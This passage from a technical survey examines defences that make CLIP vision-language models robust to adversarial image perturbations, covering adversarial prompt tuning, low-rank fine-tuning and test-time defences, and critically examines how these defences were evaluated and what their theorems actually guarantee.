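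Replacing ViT-B/32 with ViT-B/16, which uses smaller image patches, didn't help either. After the same kind of ImageNet training, FAP averaged 45.8% accuracy on clean images and 23.2% under PGD.

All these methods may share a weakness in their training attack. Two or three gradient steps give one perturbation per image, and a prompt can overfit to perturbations of that kind. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ER-APT, which starts with a gradient attack and then evolves the perturbations by selecting the more harmful ones, combining them and adding random changes. The prompt then trains on a wider region around each image. This takes more computation, and the final model still has to withstand attacks that target its learned prompt.

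### Low-rank updates on attacked images

Low-rank updates can change the image encoder's weights, so they don't have the limitation of text prompts. AdvCLIP-LoRA, the method from *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, trains the same kind of update as CLIP-LoRA, W₀ + BA, while also training a perturbation δ. Each iteration alternates between the two:

1. The algorithm draws a batch of M images and adds the current perturbation to them.
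2. It averages the gradient of the loss with respect to δ over the batch, moves δ in the direction that raises the loss, and projects it back into the allowed range.
3. It then adjusts A and B to lower the loss on the newly perturbed batch.

The perturbation update is

$$\delta_t = \Pi\Big(\delta_{t-1} + \frac{\eta_\delta}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(W_{t-1};\,x_i+\delta_{t-1},\,y_i)\Big)$$

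where η_δ is the step size. In the experiments, the algorithm repeats this update τ times before each change to the weights. More repetitions give a stronger training attack. These are averages over the eight datasets for ViT-B/16, with clean accuracy first and then accuracy under 20-step PGD at the stated budget of 2:

| Method | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-LoRA | 78.1 / 8.3 | 81.2 / 8.9 | 85.0 / 10.0 |
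| AdvCLIP-LoRA, τ = 1 | 70.9 / 13.3 | 79.3 / 35.5 | 84.5 / 39.0 |
| AdvCLIP-LoRA, τ = 6 | 63.2 / 20.1 | 79.6 / 59.8 | 83.8 / 67.0 |

With one image per class, six attack steps lowered clean accuracy by 15 points and raised accuracy under attack by 12, though DTD showed no gain under attack. The results with four and sixteen images per class look far better than any prompt method's, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. With ten attack steps and sixteen images per class, AdvCLIP-LoRA scored 92.0% under attack on Caltech101, only four points below its clean accuracy.

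### How strong was the evaluation attack?

This attack may have been weaker than its stated budget suggests. The evaluation also used FGSM, the single-step attack, with a budget of 10, and the undefended 16-shot CLIP-LoRA kept 14.6% accuracy on ImageNet. If that budget means 10/255, accuracy should have been lower than the 6.7% that Wang, Jia and colleagues found for zero-shot CLIP with the same encoder under FGSM at 8/255. Ordinary few-shot training is unlikely to explain the difference.

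One possible explanation is that the attack budget applies to normalised colour values rather than the original pixels. CLIP normalises colour values by subtracting a mean and dividing by about 0.27, so a change of 2/255 in the normalised values is a change of only about 0.5/255 in the original pixels. Both attacks would then be much weaker than their stated budgets suggest, although other differences in the tests could have the same effect.

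The FGSM results also jump in a way that the training method doesn't explain. On Food101 with sixteen shots, increasing the attack steps from four to six raised accuracy under FGSM from 32.7% to 66.2%, while PGD accuracy rose by only 7 points and clean accuracy hardly changed. Caltech101 and DTD show similar jumps between four and six steps at every number of shots, but OxfordPets and Flowers102 don't. I suspect an evaluation setting changed between these runs.

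AdvCLIP-LoRA may still make CLIP more robust, since it and CLIP-LoRA faced the same nominal PGD attack and the gap in accuracy between them is large. But the absolute figures need confirmation from a stronger test, such as AutoAttack with the budget stated in original pixel values.

### What the convergence theorem covers

AdvCLIP-LoRA comes with a mathematical guarantee, which is unusual for few-shot methods. Let W stand for the adapted weights and define

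$$\Phi(W) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(W;\,x+\delta,\,y)\big]$$

where Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. Under the theorem's assumptions, the algorithm finds weights at which the gradient of Φ is no longer than a chosen tolerance ν. The number of iterations grows in proportion to 1/ν² and the total number of gradient calculations to 1/ν⁴, so halving the tolerance takes up to 16 times as many calculations. A small gradient only means that small changes to the weights would barely improve Φ. The loss itself can still be high.

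The attacker in Φ is also weaker than in the usual definition of robustness, because the maximum is taken outside the average and a single perturbation has to work for all images. Even when Φ is low, the loss can therefore still be high under attacks aimed at individual images, which PGD normally makes at test time.

An implementation could easily keep a separate perturbation for each image in a batch. That would more plausibly produce the reported protection against PGD, but it isn't the algorithm in the theorem.

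The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly concave in δ. This means that it curves downwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, so there is only one worst perturbation. Experiments by Mądry and colleagues on other classifiers contradict this, since their searches found many harmful perturbations far apart from one another.

CLIP's own loss gives another reason for doubt. With two classes and a small perturbation, the gap between their similarities is roughly linear in δ, and the cross-entropy is

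$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) \approx \log\Big(1+\exp\big(-(m + g\cdot\delta)/\tau_c\big)\Big)$$

where m is the gap before the attack, g its gradient and τ_c CLIP's temperature. This function curves upwards along g and is flat in every direction at right angles to it. The loss therefore has the wrong curvature under the same linear approximation that explains why tiny perturbations fool CLIP. Subtracting a large enough penalty on the size of δ would make a smooth loss strongly concave, but the algorithm includes no such penalty.

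The experiments differ from the analysed version in other ways. The theorem applies to weights drawn at random from all iterations, while the experiments keep the weights with the highest validation accuracy, which requires extra labelled images. The theorem assumes fresh random samples and one perturbation update per iteration, but the actual training goes through the whole support set in fixed batches, with up to ten updates for each. The required batch size also grows in proportion to 1/ν², whereas the experiments used batches of 16 images for ImageNet and 32 for the other datasets. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* acknowledges most of these differences and calls such gaps common, but the theorem still adds little reason to trust the reported accuracy under attack.

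### Are low-rank updates better than prompts?

The published results don't show which of FAP, AdvCLIP-LoRA and APT is most robust, because a ranking by robust accuracy would mostly reflect differences in their test conditions. FAP's main few-shot figures are for ViT-B/32 under 100-step PGD at 1/255, while the AdvCLIP-LoRA figures above are for ViT-B/16 under 20-step PGD at a stated budget of 2. APT starts from an encoder already trained on attacked images, which the other two don't need.

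The AdvCLIP-LoRA paper reports higher accuracy on clean images for its method than for APT, FAP, ER-APT and other robust prompt methods, using ViT-B/32 and sixteen shots. However, the figures for the prompt methods come from the ER-APT paper, and a method trained against weaker perturbations can keep more of its clean accuracy. A fair comparison would use the same encoder, support images and training budget for both kinds of method, then attack each finished model separately with AutoAttack.

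Chen and colleagues (2026) give a more consistent ranking of methods that adapt only prompts. They train all the prompt methods with three-step PGD and test them with 100 steps, both at 4/255. Their method, ADAPT, learns a text prompt alongside decoy prompts, and ADAPT-M adds image prompts. With 1, 4 and 16 images per class, ADAPT-M has the highest average robust accuracy on the 11 datasets and the highest harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy. With one image per class, the text-only ADAPT has robust accuracy 0.9 points higher than APT and 1.9 points higher than the unadapted TeCoA encoder.

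The differences remain small at sixteen shots when the test uses only classes from the support set. These averages cover half of each dataset's classes:

| Method | Prompts | Clean | PGD, 100 steps, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | hand-written | 44.5 | 14.6 |
| APT | text | 58.6 | 27.4 |
| ADAPT | text | 60.0 | 27.5 |
| FAP | image and text | 58.0 | 28.0 |
| ADAPT-M | image and text | 56.8 | 28.5 |

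Adapting to the task nearly doubles robust accuracy, but the four prompt methods are within 1.1 points of each other, so more elaborate prompts have added very little on classes the user has images of. ADAPT-M has the lowest clean accuracy of the four.

Liu and colleagues report a much larger gain at the smaller perturbation budget of 1/255. With sixteen training images per class, their closed-loop prompting averages 65.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 34.6% for FAP. But the method also combines predictions from 32 random views of each test image, while FAP classifies each image once, so the result reflects both few-shot training and a defence applied at prediction time.

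## Why does robustness learned on some classes fail on others?

Learning prompts on attacked images can make CLIP harder to fool on the classes in the support set but easier to fool on other classes. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported training APT's text prompts on half of Caltech101's classes. During training, the loss on attacked test images stayed stable for these base classes but rose for the new ones. This gap appeared at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and for training runs of 50 to 200 passes, so it doesn't come from one bad setting.

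### The gap between base and new classes

Zhou and colleagues, who developed FAP, introduced the base-to-new test with attacked images. The table compares Chen and colleagues' results on new classes with their base-class results given earlier, again for ViT-B/32 and averaged over the 11 standard datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255. All the methods start from the same image encoder, trained on attacked images with TeCoA, and the prompt methods then use 16 images per base class.

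| Method | Prompts | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | hand-written | 44.5 / 14.6 | 42.2 / 16.1 |
| APT | text | 58.6 / 27.4 | 30.1 / 11.0 |
| ADAPT | text | 60.0 / 27.5 | 39.0 / 15.7 |
| FAP | image and text | 58.0 / 28.0 | 39.8 / 16.2 |
| ADAPT-M | image and text | 56.8 / 28.5 | 41.4 / 17.8 |

Training with APT nearly doubled robust accuracy on base classes but lowered it on new classes to 10.96%, compared with 16.14% without training.

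Much of this loss has little to do with attacks. On new classes, APT's clean accuracy is 29% lower than TeCoA's in relative terms, and its robust accuracy is 32% lower. Prompts trained on clean images cause similar damage. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* (2025) found that CoOp's learned prompts give some new classes text vectors that no longer reflect how the classes relate in meaning. *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, which introduced KgCoOp, found across 11 datasets that accuracy on new classes fell most where CoOp had moved the text vectors furthest from those of the hand-written prompts.

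Chen and colleagues do have some evidence of a separate problem with attacks, because the gap between the losses on attacked and clean images also widened for new classes. But cross-entropy rises when a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers, so the gap can widen without more images failing only under attack.

The damage seems to depend on how varied the training classes are. On EuroSAT, which has only five base classes, APT's robust accuracy on the five new classes was 5.3%, compared with 22.4% for TeCoA. When Chen and colleagues trained APT on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on ten other datasets, its robust accuracy averaged 11.7%, slightly above TeCoA's 10.9%.

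### A two-feature example

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to shortcuts, which are features that help classify attacked images of the base classes but don't carry over to other classes. In their account, the prompts learn to undo the particular perturbations that the training attack produces for the base classes. Their example has two classes and two features. In each pair of numbers below, the first is a feature tied to the meaning of the class, and the second is a shortcut.

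| | Positive class | Negative class |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (1.5, 3.0) | (−1.5, −3.0) |
| New | (1.5, −3.0) | (−1.5, 3.0) |

Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" when a weighted sum of two features is above zero. The base classes lie twice as far apart on the shortcut as on the other feature, so natural weights are 2 for the shortcut and 1 for the other feature. A positive base example then scores 1.5 + 6 = 7.5, but a positive new example scores 1.5 − 6 = −4.5 and is misclassified even without an attack. If the shortcut's weight is 0 instead, both examples score 1.5 and are classified correctly.

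Adversarial training further favors the shortcut because using it improves robustness on the base classes. An attacker can lower a linear score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the classifier with weights 1 and 2 withstands changes of up to 2.5 on these classes, while the one that uses only the meaning feature withstands 1.5. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, standard adversarial prompt tuning relied on the shortcut and had 0% robust accuracy on the new classes.

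The example shows how robustness could fail to transfer, but it does not show that CLIP's prompts learn patterns specific to an attack. The shortcut in the example is an ordinary feature of the data, and the example is built so that the shortcut reverses on the new classes. A classifier trained on clean examples could make the same mistake.

### How ADAPT uses decoy prompts

ADAPT (Adversarial Disentangled Prompt Tuning) trains one target prompt for later use and a small pool of decoy prompts to absorb the shortcuts. The text-only version has two decoys. Each training step works as follows:

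1. A three-step PGD attack perturbs the images to raise the target prompt's loss.
2. ADAPT picks one decoy at random and trains it to classify the perturbed images correctly, while pushing its text vectors away from the hand-written ones.
3. ADAPT trains the target prompt on the same perturbed images, while keeping it close to the hand-written prompt and at right angles to the decoy.

With t for the target prompt's text vectors, w for the hand-written ones, and t̄ and d̄ for the averages of the target's and decoy's vectors over all classes, the target prompt's loss is

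$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta) + \beta\,\|t - w\|_1 + \lambda\cos^2(\bar t, \bar d)$$

The second term, the anchor, sums the absolute differences from the hand-written vectors. The third term is zero when the two averages are at right angles. The weights are β = 30 and λ = 0.05. ADAPT discards the decoys after training, so classification is as fast as with APT. On ImageNet, training took 9.7 hours instead of 5.8 and needed more than twice the memory.

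The right-angle term compares only the averages of the text vectors, but predictions depend on the differences between the classes' text vectors. Adding the same vector to every class's text vector changes the average but shifts all the scores equally, so the prediction stays the same. A target and a decoy could therefore have averages at right angles and still separate the classes in the same way.

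### How much robustness does ADAPT recover?

ADAPT raised robust accuracy on new classes from APT's 10.96% to 15.65%, with no loss on base classes. This recovers most of the accuracy APT lost but is still below the 16.14% that TeCoA achieves with hand-written prompts. Because the test evaluates base and new classes separately, a user could do better by using ADAPT's prompt for the base classes and the hand-written prompt for the new ones. ADAPT-M is the only version that clearly beats TeCoA on new classes, with 17.76%. At 1/255, robust accuracy on new classes was 31.7% for APT, 38.0% for ADAPT, 41.6% for TeCoA and 45.9% for ADAPT-M.

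The advantage shrinks under AutoAttack. On the new classes of ten datasets, excluding ImageNet, the published averages at 4/255 are 8.6% for APT, 12.2% for FAP, 12.6% for ADAPT, 13.2% for TeCoA with hand-written prompts and 13.8% for ADAPT-M. These averages are probably too low by about a tenth of their value, because the clean and PGD averages in the same comparison match the individual results only if the total for ten datasets is divided by eleven. Correcting this wouldn't change the ranking, and ADAPT-M would still lead TeCoA by less than a percentage point.

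Chen and colleagues also designed an attack that uses the decoys to choose which wrong classes to target. It lowered ADAPT's robust accuracy on new classes from 15.65% to 13.66%. AutoAttack, which ignores the decoys, lowers it about as much, so knowing the decoys seems to help an attacker little.

To see which parts of ADAPT matter, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the results on new classes:

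| Version | Clean | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| without pushing decoys away from the hand-written prompt | 38.3 | 15.0 |
| without the pool of decoys | 36.4 | 14.8 |
| without the right-angle term | 37.5 | 13.2 |
| without the anchor | 34.1 | 12.5 |
| APT | 30.1 | 11.0 |

Removing the anchor to the hand-written prompt did the most harm. Without the right-angle term, the decoys no longer affect the target prompt, so the 13.2% in the row without this term comes from the anchor alone. The anchor therefore accounts for 7.4 points of ADAPT's 8.9-point gain over APT in clean accuracy, and 2.2 points of its 4.7-point gain under attack.

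The decoys appear to add the other 2.5 points, but this is less certain because the row label "without the pool" is ambiguous. It presumably means with a single decoy. If it means with no decoys, the row describes the same training as the row without the right-angle term. The 1.6-point difference between the two rows would then be noise, and so could much of the decoys' apparent benefit.

### What does the theorem guarantee?

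Chen and colleagues also prove a condition under which ADAPT's target prompt stays correct on new classes however the shortcuts vary. They split each unit-length image vector into a meaning part and a perpendicular shortcut part of length at most B. They assume the hand-written text vectors lie entirely in the meaning part of the space, so shortcuts can't affect their scores.

Let γ be the margin by which the true class leads every other class under the hand-written prompts. The semantic deviation ε_sem is the largest distance between a learned text vector and its hand-written counterpart. The shortcut leakage ε_U is the length of the largest shortcut component in any learned text vector. The prediction is correct if

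$$\gamma > 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{sem}} + 2B\,\varepsilon_{U}$$

Each term has a factor of two because the true class's score can fall while a rival's rises. If the deviation and the leakage are both 0.02 and B is 0.5, the margin must exceed 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06.

CLIP's margins are usually much smaller. The theorem requires a lead over the closest wrong class, and *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) found a median lead of only 0.005 for the original ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100. The average similarity was 0.26 between an image and its correct description and 0.20 over all pairs. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) similarly found that similarities between CIFAR-10 images and their correct labels peak around 0.25.

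Learned prompts may also move much further than 0.02. On ImageNet, the mean squared distance between learned and hand-written text vectors was 0.18 for CoOp and 0.006 with KgCoOp's usual penalty, or distances of about 0.42 and 0.08. A deviation of 0.08 would require a margin of 0.16 before counting any leakage. ADAPT uses a different penalty, so its prompts may stay closer.

The leakage term is unnecessary. The image vector has length one, so moving a text vector by 0.02 in any direction changes its score by at most 0.02. Under the theorem's assumptions, a margin above 0.04 is therefore enough for the guarantee, however much of the movement is along shortcuts. The guarantee follows from the anchor alone, so it is not a reason to add decoys.

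The theorem also cannot guarantee more robustness than the hand-written prompt already has, because it covers only images that this prompt classifies correctly with some margin. For new classes under attack at 4/255, these make up at most 16.14% of images on average.

### Can the split into meaning and shortcut be observed?

Chen and colleagues describe the split as an abstraction, but they looked for something like it in CLIP's image vectors on the texture dataset DTD. With the hand-written prompt as a fixed classifier, they trained a matrix on attacked base-class images to extract a part of each vector that helps with those classes. They then tested this part and the remainder separately:

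| Part of the image vector | Base classes, clean / PGD | New classes, clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted part ("shortcut") | 37.3 / 15.7 | 22.5 / 10.7 |
| Remainder ("meaning") | 19.9 / 9.8 | 30.6 / 15.0 |
| Whole vector | 32.9 / 16.1 | 34.3 / 18.5 |

Some of the information in the vector is clearly more useful for the base classes than for the new ones, but this isn't the split that the theorem assumes. A shortcut part would be at right angles to every hand-written text vector, so it would give all classes the same score. The extracted part instead classifies 37.3% of base-class images correctly with the hand-written prompt, compared with about 4% expected from guessing. Removing it also lowers accuracy on the new classes, whereas removing a misleading shortcut should have raised it.

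### Tying attacked predictions to clean ones

Several other methods try to limit overfitting by making the model treat attacked and clean images alike. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) proposed CAPT, which learns prompts in both encoders. It trains on correct labels for clean images and adds two KL penalties. One keeps predictions for attacked images close to the adapted model's predictions for clean images, and the other keeps them close to those of the frozen model without learned prompts.

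An adaptive weight a on the frozen model's penalty is meant to favour whichever model is more reliable:

$$a = \frac{e^{L_0}}{e^{L_0}+e^{L_\theta}}$$

Here L₀ is the frozen model's loss on clean images and L_θ is the adapted model's. As printed, the formula gives more weight to the less reliable model, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues intend. If the frozen model has a loss of 2 and the adapted model a loss of 0.5, the frozen model gets 82% of the weight. This may be a misprint.

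With 16 images per class on StanfordCars, training on attacked images alone gave 44.4% clean accuracy and 36.7% under attack. CAPT gave 76.1% and 35.7%, so it mainly improved clean accuracy. The evidence that the frozen model helps robustness carry over is weaker. After training on ImageNet, CAPT's frozen-model penalty added 3.3 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet itself and 3.0 on the very similar ImageNet-V2, but only 1.0 on ImageNet-R and 0.4 on ImageNet-Sketch. These datasets share ImageNet's classes, so they don't test whether robustness carries over to new classes.

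In *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution* (AAAI 2026), Feng, Wu and colleagues tested their method, CBA-FAPT, on new classes. The method computes how much each image patch and each word contributes to the match between image and text, and penalises differences in these contributions between clean and attacked images. With ViT-B/32 under a 100-step PGD attack at 1/255, it reached 25.4% robust accuracy on new classes, compared with 21.9% for FAP.

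Most of that gain comes from a simpler change, which is adding the ordinary loss on clean images. Training on attacked images alone gave 20.3%, and adding the clean loss raised this to 23.4%, already above FAP. The maps added the last two points. Zhou and colleagues had found that adding clean images to the adversarial loss lowered accuracy on base classes, but Feng and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on both halves of the classes. They may disagree because of how the two losses are balanced, as Feng and colleagues give attacked images five times the weight of clean ones.

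Varying the training attack works about as well as these penalties. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* introduces ER-APT, which evolves a wider range of perturbations for training. It reached 26.3% robust accuracy on new classes, compared with the same 21.9% for FAP. This fits Chen and colleagues' idea that prompts overfit to the perturbations used in training, although ER-APT also raised robust accuracy on base classes, from 38.1% to 41.8%. *MoAPT* (2025) instead trains a mixture of prompts.

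These figures cannot be compared directly with ADAPT's. When Chen and colleagues tested FAP at 1/255, its robust accuracy on new classes was 43.3%, about twice the 21.9% above, because they started from TeCoA's encoder instead of the original CLIP.

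## Can defences at prediction time replace adversarial training?

Defences at prediction time process each test image, usually without changing CLIP's weights. They keep most of CLIP's clean accuracy, and many have higher reported accuracy under attack than adversarially trained encoders. Nearly all of these results come from tests where the attacker doesn't know about the defence. The advantage shrinks or disappears in the few tests where the attacker does. For example, the defence MAC averages 45.2% accuracy over ten datasets when the attack targets plain CLIP, but *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* reports 17.5% for an attack that accounts for MAC.

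### Counterattacking the image

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, use PGD, the attacker's own method, as a defence. Their test-time counterattack (TTC) assumes that an attack has left the image's vector in the wrong place, so moving it away should help. It looks for a small change that moves the vector as far as possible from its current position:

$$\delta_{\text{TTC}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255}\ \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|$$

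This requires no label, but it would also move the vectors of clean images away from where they belong. TTC therefore begins by adding random noise n and measuring the relative movement

$$\tau_n = \frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

Xing and colleagues found that the embeddings of attacked images change unusually little under weak noise, which they call false stability. TTC measures this change as a ratio. If the ratio is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and adds only the noise. Otherwise, it takes two counterattack steps and adds a weighted average of the perturbations so far, with 87% of the weight on the last one.

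With ViT-B/32 and 10-step PGD at 1/255, TTC raised average accuracy under attack over 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2%. The attacker knew CLIP's weights but not that TTC was in use. Average clean accuracy fell by less than two points, though on ImageNet it fell from 59.7% to 49.4%. Against attacks at 4/255, Xing and colleagues used five counterattack steps and reached 20.6%, but clean ImageNet accuracy dropped to 34.0%. A user would have to choose the number of steps without knowing how large a perturbation the attacker will use.

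MAC (Multi-view guided Adaptive Counterattack) counterattacks both the image and a randomly altered copy, then averages their class scores. It sets the strength of each counterattack by how far a further random alteration moves the vector. With the published settings, the strength rises from 0.7% to 99.3% as the measured movement goes from 0.65 to 0.75, so each counterattack is practically either on or off, although *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* presents the adjustment as gradual. Under 100-step PGD at 4/255, again by an attacker unaware of the defences, MAC averaged 45.2% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 6.8% for TTC.

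### Tuning the prompt and averaging over views

R-TPT (robust test-time prompt tuning) makes 63 or 64 randomly altered views of each test image. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, started from an older method that tunes the prompt to minimise the entropy H of the average prediction, which makes that average more confident. They split this objective into two parts. With p_b for the predicted probabilities of view b, p̄ for their average and B for the number of views used,

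$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big[H(p_b) + \text{KL}(p_b\,\|\,\bar p)\Big]$$

The second part pulls the views' predictions together. This does little harm on clean images, but the prediction for an attacked original can be confident and wrong, and the other views are then pulled towards that wrong prediction. R-TPT drops this part and minimises only the average entropy of the views' separate predictions. It updates four context vectors in one step, using the views with the most confident predictions.

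R-TPT then combines the predictions of all the views. Each view's reliability is its average cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours among the views, and a softmax turns these values into weights. The attacked original image usually lies far from the altered views, and its weight is close to zero in an example from Sheng and colleagues.

With ViT-B/16, R-TPT averaged 41.2% accuracy on eight datasets under 100-step PGD at 4/255. The attacker computed the perturbations on CLIP before any tuning, so they were not optimised against the defence. Even undefended CLIP lost no accuracy on one of the eight datasets, FGVCAircraft, which suggests that its images were never attacked. On the other seven, CLIP averaged 0.0% and R-TPT 43.7%.

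Prompt tuning contributes little to this robustness. In an ablation with ResNet-50 at 1/255, Sheng and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 2.4% for plain CLIP and 3.6% with entropy minimisation alone. Averaging the views without tuning gave 41.3%, and the full method gave 45.8%. Tuning was more useful for clean accuracy, which averaging alone lowered.

TAPT is another method that tunes prompts for each test image. It changes both text and image prompts, and tries to bring the statistics of the image's features closer to precomputed statistics of clean images. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* measured an average accuracy of 12.3% for TAPT at 4/255, using ViT-B/16 and an attacker unaware of the defence. COLA, from Zhu and colleagues, projects the image vector onto the space spanned by the class descriptions, then matches a set of image views with a set of descriptions, without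 tuning any prompts.

### Correcting the vector with noise

Another group of defences corrects the image's vector directly. They add Gaussian noise to M copies of the image, average the copies' vectors into an anchor a, and move the original vector towards or past it:

$$a = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(x+\sigma\eta_i), \qquad f' = f(x) + \alpha\,\big(a-f(x)\big)$$

Here η_i is random noise and σ sets its strength. The noise disrupts the attacker's carefully chosen pixel changes, so the anchor should be closer to the clean image's vector than the attacked image's vector is. Setting α = 1 replaces the original vector with the anchor, and a larger α moves the vector past the anchor.

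Two earlier methods, AOM and Defend-CLIP, use σ = 0.1 and α = 1.2 for all images they correct. Malik and colleagues found that stronger attacks require more noise, while too much noise harms clean and weakly attacked images. ReACT-CLIP therefore chooses the noise for each image:

1. It measures how far the vector moves under weak noise (σ = 0.02) and stronger noise (σ = 0.05). These distances are d_low and d_high.
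2. It computes the relative increase, r = (d_high − d_low)/d_low, which tends to be larger for stronger attacks.
3. It builds the anchor from ten copies with noise of strength 0.03 + 0.042r, then applies the correction with α = 2.
4. It keeps the original vector unless r + J is at least 0.7, where J measures how much a mild random alteration changes the class probabilities.

If the two movements are 0.10 and 0.25, r is 1.5, so ReACT-CLIP corrects the vector using noise of strength 0.093. If they are 0.10 and 0.12, r is 0.2, and ReACT-CLIP leaves the vector unchanged unless J is at least 0.5.

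The table gives averages over 12 datasets for ViT-B/32 under 10-step PGD. For all the prediction-time defences, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not the defence.

| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, adversarially trained | 43.2 | 26.4 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| FARE, adversarially trained | 54.4 | 22.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| TTC | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 |
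| MAC | 66.1 | 23.7 | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| AOM | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 13.3 |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 10.6 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.8 |

ReACT-CLIP's measured accuracy changes little with the size of the perturbation, rising from 58.5% to 61.0% as the budget grows. MAC shows a larger rise, and AOM is more accurate under attack at 1/255 than on clean images. Worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget, and it can't exceed clean accuracy because an attacker could leave the images unchanged. These patterns are possible only because the attack is computed on plain CLIP, without the defence. A larger perturbation computed this way can be easier for the defence to detect and undo.

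### How accuracy under attack exceeded clean accuracy

Malik and colleagues also found a counting error that can inflate the results of defences based on noise-averaged correction. Suppose CLIP classifies 66 of 100 images correctly before any attack. A tester who attacks all 100 also perturbs the 34 that CLIP already misclassifies, which a real attacker would leave alone. The attack uses the true label to push these images further from their correct classes, so a defence that reverses the perturbation can move an image into the correct class for the first time. The tester then counts that image as robust.

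Malik and colleagues measured the effect by varying the settings of AOM and Defend-CLIP on 12 datasets where plain CLIP's clean accuracy averaged 66.5%. At α = 2.4 and the best noise level, apparent accuracy under attack reached 73.5% at 1/255 and 85.3% at 16/255. When they applied the correction to the misclassified images without attacking them first, it fixed almost none, which is good evidence that the attack itself had supplied the information about the right class.

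The 85.3% comes from a much stronger correction than either method normally uses. At Defend-CLIP's published settings, the counting error added between 0.5 and 4.5 points, only a small part of that method's reported robustness. The table above avoids this error by attacking only images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly. However, the attack still does not take the defence into account, which is why AOM can remain more accurate under attack than on clean images.

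### Combining trained prompts with 32 views

Closed-loop bidirectional prompting, from Liu and colleagues, combines adversarial training with a defence at prediction time. Like adversarial prompt learning, it trains small networks on attacked images beforehand, while keeping the encoders frozen. One network turns the class descriptions into extra inputs for the image encoder, and another uses the resulting image vector to adjust the text prompt for that image. At prediction time, the method does this for 32 random views of each test image and, much like R-TPT, gives more weight to views whose vectors resemble those of their neighbours.

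After training on ImageNet with two-step PGD at 1/255, the method scored 58.42% on ImageNet with ViT-B/32 under a 10-step PGD attack with a budget and step size of 1/255. Clean accuracy was 65.96%. These ImageNet results don't show robustness on a new task, since the method was trained on that dataset, but the average over nine other datasets was still 52.1%.

Liu and colleagues say the attacker had access to every part of the defence. They report 38.41% for TTC on ImageNet, the same figure that Xing and colleagues obtained with an attacker unaware of TTC. If the new method did face the stronger attacker, this comparison understates its lead over TTC. But a ten-step attack is a weak test of a system that draws random views, and repeating a longer attack eight times cut the 16-shot version's accuracy on OxfordPets by about 30 points.

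Liu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that averages the gradient over four random draws at each step. It reduced the accuracy of closed-loop prompting from 86.9% in the main test to 73.1% on Caltech101, and from 39.0% to 28.7% on DTD. R-TPT scored 45.8% and 12.8% under the same kind of attack. Closed-loop prompting therefore seems to keep substantial robustness at 1/255, but less than the main test indicated.

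The loop itself contributes little. In 16-shot tests under 100-step PGD at 1/255, running the same parts once in sequence instead of in a loop lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on both Caltech101 and DTD. A version without the two networks or the fixed starting description still scored 84.5% on Caltech101, against 92.0% for the full method, and 35.6% on DTD, against 57.6%. Much of the robustness therefore comes from what this version keeps, presumably the learned context and the 32 views.

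The method comes with a stability theorem, but it doesn't guarantee correct predictions. For a perturbation δ, the loop's final image vector moves by at most

$$\frac{L_x}{1-q}\,\|\delta\|$$

where L_x is the image encoder's sensitivity to changes in the image and q measures how strongly one pass through the loop affects the next. Liu and colleagues estimate q at about 0.0001, so the bound is almost exactly L_x times the size of the perturbation. The loop hardly amplifies an attack, but the theorem doesn't show that it reduces one.

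### When the attacker knows about the defence

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) retested six recent prediction-time defences for CLIP. It reports that earlier evaluations "substantially overestimated" their robustness and that they fail under basic adaptive attacks. A new attack that targets their shared weakness markedly reduced the robustness of a range of such defences in tests on 13 datasets.

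Each of the six defences keeps or changes CLIP's prediction based on a measurement meant to separate clean images from attacked ones. But the attacker controls the pixels being measured, and the usual attacks produce only some of the perturbations within the budget. A measurement that separates these from clean images can still fail on other perturbations.

The same concern applies to the noise test in TTC, the movement measured by MAC and the score that triggers ReACT-CLIP's correction. False stability depends on how an image was attacked. Xing and colleagues note that an earlier study found attacked images to be more sensitive to small noise than clean ones, which is the opposite of false stability.

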